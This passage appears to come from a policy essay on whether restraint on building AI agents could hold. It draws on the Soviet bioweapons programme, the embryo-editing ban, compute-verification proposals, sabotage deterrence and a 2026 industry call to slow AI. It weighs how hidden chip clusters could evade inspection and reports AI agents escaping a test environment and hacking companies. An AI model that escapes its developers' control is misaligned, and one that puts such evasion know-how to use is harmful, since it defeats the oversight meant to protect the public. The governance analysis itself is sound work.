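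Two competitors had thus announced much the same precaution within 24 days, which is some evidence of a norm among Chinese developers. But they may have been trying to avoid penalties. In mid-October, the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, along with restrictions on tools that find software flaws. Alibaba had a month to respond to the proposal. Moonshot had only about a week before its launch, probably too little time to change how it trained K3.1 Pro, though it may have expected the proposal. Fear of penalties could also restrain developers, but only as long as the government wanted it to.

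It is even less clear that safety explains why Alibaba kept the weights. Its announcement gives no reason, and a company that keeps its weights doesn't have to compete with others selling access to the same model. But Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, on how companies like Moonshot still sell subscriptions and access to models they have published. Moonshot's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion by August. Since both approaches can make money, Alibaba could easily change course again.

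If it does, the change can go only one way for any given model. Alibaba can still publish Qwen4-Max, but it can't withdraw Qwen3.8-Max. A government that wants to prevent publication has one advantage in that the publisher acts openly and is easy to identify. But the threat of a penalty has to deter the publisher beforehand, because punishment afterwards doesn't remove any of the copies.

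## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the problem of detecting a state's AI agents

Unlike a company that publishes a model, a state can build AI agents in secret. No treaty yet forbids states to build them. The best documented case of a state secretly breaking a ban is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty for about twenty years.

### Biopreparat

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stocks of biological weapons and do only defensive research on them, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. The convention came into force on 26 March 1975.

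In April 1974, between those two dates, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, greatly enlarging the weapons programme it had promised to end. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organisation, but it developed weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and its network included five major institutes for military research, three pilot plants and five factories that could make either civilian products or weapons. Its scientists altered bacteria to resist a range of antibiotics.

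An accident nearly exposed the programme. In the spring of 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and anthrax escaped to a nearby ceramics factory and beyond. By the Soviet count, 96 people fell ill and 66 of them died. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also cites witnesses who put the deaths at about 105 and an article that put them as high as a thousand. Nobody knows the true number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant but could not prove it.

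Defectors provided better evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than Western intelligence services had suspected. Ken Alibek, the former first deputy director of Biopreparat, confirmed this after defecting to the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

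### Why the convention did not expose it

The convention had no inspectors and did not require states to declare their laboratories. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The ban also depends on purpose. States may grow dangerous microbes such as anthrax to develop vaccines and other protection, but not to make weapons. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how Soviet scientists made a harmless vaccine strain resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. Scientists could use the same skill to make a deadly strain that antibiotics don't cure. Even an inspector inside the laboratory might not have been able to tell from the equipment which strain the scientists were making.

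### A stored weapon or a leak

People who expect somebody to defeat collective restraint can fairly cite the Soviet programme, in which a large state violated the ban for two decades while publicly supporting it. But no global catastrophe followed, because the Soviet military stored its weapons and never used them in a war. A stored weapon does nothing until somebody orders its use, and a government has strong reasons not to, since its enemy may retaliate and the disease may spread to its own people.

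The trained weights of an AI agent can also sit harmlessly in storage. A state might keep an agent in reserve for a wartime cyberattack, much as it would store a weapon. But most of what a state could want from an agent, such as faster weapons research or better AI, requires running it every day, and the agent is then safe only if nothing goes wrong. If a running agent has a 3% chance each year of escaping its developers' control, it has a 46% chance of escaping within twenty years.

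This is closer to the accident at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax from a plant killed people in peacetime during ordinary operation. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, which limited the deaths. An AI agent that could copy itself to other computers would be more like a contagious disease. Secrecy makes either kind of accident worse, because a government that denies having a programme can't easily warn people or ask other countries for help.

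Suspicion of a secret defection can set off unravelling, although a defection that stays secret does not. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own, and that he changed his mind only after he toured American sites in December 1991. Verification therefore has to catch states that cheat and let honest states prove that they aren't cheating.

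### How the draft AI agreement would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that includes much of what the 1972 convention lacked. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised when it was called the Singularity Institute. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in all other countries.

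The draft limits how much computing goes into training a model. It counts this in FLOP, which are single arithmetical operations.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 whose training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the amount at which the ban begins. The last row matters most for agents because developers usually turn a model into a capable agent through further training.

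The draft measures groups of chips against the H100, a chip made by NVIDIA. Verification would proceed as follows.

1. Every owner of a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reports it. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register these clusters, but an appendix expects the smallest ones to take two years to find.
2. Owners keep their chips but house them in declared facilities that inspectors can reach.
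3. Inspectors track each new chip from the factory to one of these facilities. This is feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.
4. At the facilities, inspectors use cameras, power measurements and other sensors, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch it off.
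5. States search for hidden clusters with satellites, sales records and informants, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They can also demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in any one country.

The last step, an inspection on demand, needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, a flaw similar to the veto in the Security Council. The other country would at least know about the refusal, and the draft lets both run their own intelligence operations alongside the inspections.

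The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train now, about fourteen would be enough after six years at that rate, and the draft would not require a cluster that small to be registered. They think the research ban can be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

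### How large a hidden cluster could be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of such a treaty into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

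Suppose a government hides 5,000 H100s in a large building on a military base. At the draft's price, they would cost about $156 million, which is little for a major power. The table combines the draft's estimates of training speed with estimates of power use, including cooling, from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

| H100s | Power | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Training possible in a year, as a multiple of the limit |
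|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kilowatts | 2 years | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 megawatts | 11.7 days | 31 |
| 5,000 | 8 megawatts | 2.3 days | 156 |
| 20,000 | 32 megawatts | 14 hours | 624 |

The hidden cluster would stay below the size that satellites reliably detect, yet within a year it could train a model with about fifty times the computing that DeepSeek-V3 took. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take it more than six years, so the need to hide does restrain a state that wants to train the largest models from scratch. It restrains a state much less if that state starts from a published model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the cluster would reach the draft's limit on further training in under six hours.

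The state would also have to get the chips without anyone noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner, and 5,000 would be easy to overlook among these. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

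Even 10 megawatts isn't a firm upper limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A navy might be able to power a large cluster without using the public grid.

Governments have a much better chance of catching private defectors. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s use as much electricity as about twenty American households, and they run day and night, which few businesses do. Utilities already look for loads like this. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that the growers had about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip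 cluster.

A more careful defector could spread the work over many small clusters and hide each of them behind the meter of a large business. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal one. A random inspection would then have a 0.055% chance of finding a cluster. The chance that n inspections all miss is

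(1 − 130/235,000)^n

This falls to 5% after about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year for two years. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the task is manageable.

Detection gets harder as the forbidden run gets smaller. A run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only one 16-chip cluster for two years. To have a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the possible sites, or more than 110,000 a year. The method also assumes the inspectors can trust the electricity data. A state hiding its own project could falsify the data or keep inspectors out.

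### RAND's six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), considers how states could check each other despite these problems. It covers work that uses thousands of chips over several months. A verifier has to establish four things: that operators describe their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. Verification is therefore also a weakest-link problem, because a state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to check.

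Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, a violation would escape all six only 1.6% of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them. A violation would escape the other three 12.5% of the time. Those three also depend largely on the same people. If everyone on a project is loyal, whistleblowing and interviews are likely to fail together, and spying will be harder too.

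Biopreparat suggests how long a state can keep a programme secret. It had at least 30,000 employees and ran for fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, or one senior defector per 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.3% chance of a senior defection in three years. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one defection from a closed country that rarely let its scientists travel. A treaty that rewarded informants and gave them asylum should prompt more people to come forward, but an AI project could be much smaller than Biopreparat and so have fewer people who might talk.

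### Why chips and power use don't reveal an agent

These methods measure how much computing a state does. Checking that it is not building agents requires finding out what kind of system the computing produces, which is much harder.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity flowing into a single AI chip and could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. They did not try to distinguish agents from other AI, and it's hard to see how anyone could do so from power use alone, because a model does the same kind of calculation whether it is answering a person's question or choosing an agent's next action. The wrapper program that carries out the action can run on an ordinary laptop far from the data centre.

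Inspectors would also struggle to identify agents from how they were trained. Agentic training could produce a recognisable pattern of power use, but teaching a model mathematics by trial and error would produce a similar one. A developer could also train a model to imitate written records of other agents, which would look like ordinary training on text. Inspectors would face much the same problem as someone trying to work out what a tank of anthrax was for.

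Inspectors could learn far more from the code and the training data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every cable into and out of a data centre that compute a hash of whatever passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the hash and examine it in a facility that protects the owner's secrets. An expert who saw the training tasks could probably tell whether the developer was rewarding a model for completing long jobs by itself. This could let an honest company or state prove that it wasn't building agents, but it would reveal nothing about a data centre that inspectors didn't know existed.

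Existing models are a further problem. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. They considered this difficulty tolerable when they wrote the draft because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. That assumption is less safe now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

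The draft's limit on unregistered clusters helps a little here, because it also restricts memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, while K3.1 Pro's weights take up 2,800 and would not fit even if compressed to half that size. Someone could keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, but it would then run much more slowly. Smaller agents would fit easily.

### Banning scale instead of agency

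A ban could avoid this difficulty by covering all large-scale AI, agentic or not. Scher and colleagues take this approach, as does Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Aguirre proposes an international agency that would collect reports on computing from every country with advanced chip factories or large AI projects, and could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. Inspectors would have to count operations, which they can do at least in facilities they know about, and nobody would have to agree on a definition of an agent.

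The restrictions would hinder people who want powerful AI without agency. LawZero needs a large predictor for Scientist AI, and its guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agents it checks. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would rule out both unless LawZero found a far more efficient way to train them. The ban on research might stop it from looking for one. The draft allows exceptions for uses that its technical body considers safe, such as medical technology and safety tests. LawZero could apply for an exception and let inspectors see its code and data. But Scientist AI can become an agent if somebody adds a wrapper program, so the inspectors would also have to control who used it after training.

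A ban on scale also removes the incentive that Bengio and colleagues hoped would make an agreement easier. In the earlier example, a company could earn 100 from agents or 80 from Scientist AI, so it would gain only 20 by breaking a ban on agents alone. If the ban covers both, it would gain 100. To deter cheating, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of catching a violator. If inspectors catch 10% of those who break a ban on agents and 90% of those who break a ban on scale, the fine would have to exceed 200 for the ban on agents and 111 for the ban on scale.

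On these numbers, banning scale works better, despite the burden on honest users. In general, it allows a smaller fine only if inspectors catch violators more than five times as often as under the other ban. If the older models that the draft still permits were worth 40 to the company, three times as often would be enough. Nobody has measured either detection rate, but hidden agentic work inside a permitted data centre is so hard to recognise that a fivefold difference is plausible. For a secret state cluster, the difference might be small, because inspectors would struggle to find it under either ban.

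### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Inspectors who find a violation still need someone to act on it. Parshall cites a rule from the mathematics of inspection for a violator who loses the prize when caught and pays a penalty as well. It is rational to cheat if

chance of getting caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a government thinks a powerful agent would benefit it four times as much as sanctions would hurt it, deterring it requires more than an 80% chance that inspectors will catch it in time. Few of the methods described so far would give inspectors that chance against a determined state.

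In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on a threat that requires neither trust nor a treaty. They argue that no superpower will let a rival get far ahead in AI, because the rival might use a superintelligence as a weapon or lose control of it. Each state would try to disable the other's threatening projects, and neither would try to race ahead because both would know this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

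Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secret tampering with a model and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's work on nuclear weapons, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software, and the United States used similar methods against North Korea. These cases show that states will use sabotage to stop a weapon they fear, but it does not always work, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

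The same paper says that MAIM is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. States therefore still need to detect hidden projects. American leaders could not have used a threat of sabotage to deter work at Biopreparat laboratories they didn't know about. A government with 5,000 hidden chips might reasonably expect to finish before anyone found them.

Mistakes would also be more serious under a policy of sabotage than under a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. If one of them contained a forbidden project, and intelligence services judged each site correctly 97% of the time, they would probably identify the right one but also wrongly flag about fifteen others. Inspectors could visit all sixteen without doing harm, but a state that relied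 on sabotage would have to attack mostly innocent sites or accept the risk of doing nothing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which mostly favours deterrence over a race, discusses the danger of military escalation. It also describes how deterrence could become less stable over time. If states protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat is a missile attack, and a rival would have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war. The United States made agreements in May 2025 to build advanced data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which made this choice more likely to arise outside its borders. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as targets.

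MAIM is most useful against a large, visible project in a country that fears its rival's response. It offers little protection against a small hidden computing cluster, and none against a model whose weights are already public.

### What is known of American and Chinese state programmes

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to abstain from building AI agents, and the Chinese government openly encourages companies to use them. Its best-known public programme for AI infrastructure is "East Data, West Compute", which dates from 2020 and 2021. According to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), the programme sets up national computing hubs across the country and uses clean energy in the west. An observer could not tell from the size of such a hub whether it was being used to train an agent or forecast the weather.

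In the United States, a commission that advises Congress on China has called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", a government effort to build AI with the full range of human abilities. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and interviews with more than a hundred specialists, examines how the country could set up such a project and protect it from spies and saboteurs. Neither the recommendation nor the study shows that the government has started one.

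In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that states probably did not yet run large secret AI facilities, but that this could change as governments recognised how much superintelligence might matter. Little has become public since then about either government's own work on agents, and the rules both drew up in 2026 mainly concern companies. This is only weak evidence that no secret programme exists, since the public knew almost nothing about Biopreparat for its first fifteen years.

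## The ban on editing human embryos after one scientist broke it

The Soviet government secretly broke a treaty and kept its weapons programme going for two decades. He Jiankui, a scientist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, broke a much looser ban by creating the first children from edited embryos. Chinese authorities stopped his work in November 2018, four days after the news came out, and the ban is still in place eight years later. This is encouraging for people who think scientists and governments could set a norm against building AI agents, though how encouraging depends on why the ban survived.

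### Restraint before 2018

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, distinguish this from laboratory research on embryos that won't be implanted, which several countries allow. Doctors also edit the cells of patients with diseases such as sickle cell anaemia, but those patients' children don't inherit the changes.

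No global treaty deals specifically with genome editing. Before 2018, national rules varied, and *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* sorted those of 39 countries. Twenty-five banned changes to the human germline by law and four by guidelines, while the rules of the other ten were ambiguous or merely restrictive. China was one of the four, and its 2003 guidelines set no specific penalty. Most EU countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, which prohibits heritable editing, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). For about ten years, the US Congress has attached a paragraph to its annual spending bills that stops the drug regulator from considering any trial with edited embryos.

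Scientists had mostly agreed to wait. The organisers of an international summit in 2015, who included members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said nobody should attempt heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was a broad consensus in favour. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review from April 2018, found that most statements by scientific and ethics bodies opposed heritable editing at that time. But a 2017 report from the US National Academies suggested it might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases. The norm therefore postponed heritable editing without ruling it out, so somebody could decide that the time had come.

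### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He offered them IVF and used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. To enter cells, HIV usually needs the protein this gene makes. Chinese rules normally kept men with HIV from using IVF, and one couple reportedly agreed for this reason, so the chance of a child may have mattered more to them than the editing.

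Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. *MIT Technology Review* broke the story on 25 November, after its reporter found documents about the experiment in China's public clinical trial registry. He Jiankui, who had planned to announce the births at a summit in Hong Kong that week, posted videos about them on YouTube the same day.

The first official reaction came from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which called the experiment a historic breakthrough. But on the night of 26 November, 122 Chinese scientists called it crazy and unethical, and his university said it had known nothing about the work. The summit's organisers called the procedure irresponsible two days later, and the authorities suspended his research the day after that. The university dismissed him in January 2019. A third child was born that year from a pregnancy that had already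 begun.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It also convicted two collaborators. The three had forged ethics documents and misled doctors into unknowingly implanting edited embryos. The court had to convict them of practising medicine without a licence, because breaking the 2003 guidelines wasn't itself a crime. China then closed this gap. In 2020 a new article of the Civil Code required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force from 1 March 2021, made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

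Other countries kept their bans too. A 2020 survey of 106 countries, described in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, found that 70 prohibited heritable editing outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The share with some kind of ban was 71%, compared with 74% in the earlier survey. The surveys cover different countries, so the small difference is weak evidence of change, but there is no sign of a general retreat from bans.

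The three children are still the only confirmed births from heritable editing with CRISPR. There may have been others, since an edited child looks like any other and a more secretive scientist would not have registered a trial. But at least one scientist who wanted to follow did not. Denis Rebrikov, in Russia, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues report that as of May 2025 he had not done so because the Russian authorities had not approved it. He resembles a developer in the threshold model who is ready to move once somebody else has, but the need for permission seems to have held him back.

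### Why the ban survived, and whether AI agents are similar

The harm was confined to a few people. An edit affects one child and perhaps that child's descendants. If someone with one edited copy of a gene has two children, on average one inherits it, so the number of carriers stays about the same from one generation to the next. Governments had years to respond. The failures of today's agents, such as deleted emails, have also been limited, but the objection to abstention concerns later agents that could copy themselves to other computers within hours. If those agents are possible, this condition would not hold for them.

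Rivals also had little to gain by following He Jiankui. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing helps those whose embryos would all be affected, and Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States, or less than one in 300,000. The numbers are higher elsewhere, with perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa at risk of passing sickle cell disease to every child. Even so, no clinic lost its patients because He had gone first. Companies that refuse to build AI agents do lose customers to those that build them, so rivals have more to gain by following when agents are already on sale.

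The third condition was that the work needed clinics and patients. He Jiankui could not start a pregnancy alone, and each person he involved might have stopped or exposed him. This made the work harder but did not prevent it, because he deceived the doctors. Agentic training is similarly constrained by the chips it requires, but somebody with a published model and their own hardware can avoid that constraint. Software is also much quicker to test. A programmer can try a new wrapper the afternoon they write it, while a pregnancy takes nine months and some effects of an edit might not show for decades.

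Finally, He Jiankui hoped his peers would see his work as a triumph, but they condemned him at once, and he lost his job and went to prison. By contrast, OpenAI hired the builder of OpenClaw, who had broken no rule because none existed. Some eminent AI researchers do condemn building powerful agents, but many of their colleagues work for companies that sell such agents. A norm against agents would require people to give up work that already pays their salaries, whereas almost nobody made a living from editing embryos for pregnancies in 2018.

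Of the four conditions, only the need for outside help applies much to AI agents, and mainly before somebody publishes a capable model. Governments could strengthen that condition with chip controls and could create penalties like China's, but they can't easily make agents unprofitable.

### The start-ups and the proposed moratorium

Since 2025 the ban on heritable editing has faced a challenge from people who hope to profit from such editing. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says they want stronger legal bans, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment. These measures are meant to deny anyone who breaks the ban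 the help they need from others.

Three months later Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, unveiled a company called Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics. It was the first to announce plans to work towards gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans* reports that other companies soon attracted attention, among them Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

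| Company | Stated aim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics | Preventing inherited disease | Closed after a dispute between its founders |
| Bootstrap Bio | Preventing disease, and wider access to genes for traits such as intelligence | Closed in late 2025 |
| Preventive | Finding out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions | Still pursuing embryo editing in May |
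| Origin Genomics, Tie's next company | Correcting severe inherited diseases | Testing its technology on cells in September |

The two closures had more to do with money and internal conflict than with the norm, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The norm may have made money harder to raise, but so would a tiny market. Even at a million dollars per child, twelve births a year would bring in only $12 million. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would eventually extend editing to couples who have some healthy embryos but produce very few. That would enlarge the market, though most such couples could still manage without editing. If each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting a disease, a couple with two embryos will have both affected about 6% of the time.

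Enhancement could be far more profitable. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry argued that editing had little medical benefit and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that it would work for intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing. If it did work, parents who disliked the idea might feel they had to use it so their children could keep up. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects reluctant users to be more typical than eager ones. The present ban has never had to withstand this kind of unravelling among parents.

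Embryo editing isn't ready even for preventing disease. CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check. If a fifth of the cells carried a harmful error, a random sample of five would miss it 33% of the time. Newer methods cut DNA less crudely, but one of them fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others, according to a June 2026 headline listed by ISCT, one of the three organisations behind the moratorium call. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but the three organisations expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade. When several companies judge separately whether the technology is ready, the most optimistic one is likely to go first.

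Companies have several possible ways round the American ban. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Tie's Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States and under independent ethical review, but she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a legal route past the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Congress could also fail to renew the ban. If there were a 5% chance of that each year, the chance of at least one lapse within ten years would be about 40%.

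Commercial interest seems to have weakened the taboo on planning heritable editing more than the ban on doing it. People now announce such plans under their own names and find investors and respected scientific advisers. Scientific bodies had already softened their language somewhat. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", and China's 2024 guidelines describe conditions under which trials might one day be acceptable. Yet no company has announced a pregnancy. The three organisations reaffirmed their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), and in August Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call for a moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. The ban will face a harder test if a company can show that editing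 is reasonably safe and sells something many parents want.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

When Bengio suggested international agreements on AI in 2023, he cited human cloning as an example, and Chinese criminal law now treats cloning and embryo editing as one offence. He added that digital technologies might bring new challenges, and speed is one of them. China's law took effect 27 months after the news about the twins, which was soon enough because nobody had followed the scientist's example. But open-weights AI models have recently caught up with the leading closed ones within months.

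A stronger reply from critics of abstention is that a ban that is occasionally broken is no model when a single violation might cause catastrophe. Scientists first edited human embryos in a laboratory in 2015, and in the eleven years since, only one scientist is known to have used edited embryos to start pregnancies. If a ban on powerful agents were also broken once every eleven years, and one violation in ten led to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe within fifty years would be about 37%. If one violation in a hundred did, the chance would be about 4%. These estimates are very rough because the violation rate comes from a single case, but they show that even a norm this successful would need good defences behind it.

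In other respects the comparison may be too pessimistic about AI. The ban on heritable editing held almost everywhere with no dedicated treaty, no international inspectors and, in China, no specific criminal penalty until after the violation. Governments that feared AI agents could do much more to enforce restraint. He Jiankui's experiment also put the children at risk rather than him, while a developer who loses control of a dangerous agent may be among its victims. Developers who believe in the danger therefore have a reason to hold back that he lacked.

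## The 2026 attempt by leading AI companies to slow down together

Before He Jiankui edited human embryos, most scientists had agreed to wait, so his peers knew at once that he had broken a norm. The companies that build the most capable AI have no such agreement about agents, and all of them sell agents. In 2026, their leaders called for a joint slowdown. This is the closest real test of the counterargument that leading companies can set norms for everyone else, but it is indirect because the slowdown concerns how fast AI improves, and none of the leaders who backed it asked anyone to stop building agents.

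### From the July letter to the November proposals

In early June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by then, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. It said a pause would hold only if the leading companies all took part and could show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero, arguing that Elon Musk would never agree to one.

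On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

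The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but none of them promised to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that these tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

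Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that other AI leaders backed him the same day. Musk, who heads the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei published, though Giansiracusa had expected him to respond differently. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, backed the general direction that evening.

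Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

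On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require evaluators inside each company, risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. According to VandeHei and Allen's (2026) summary in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

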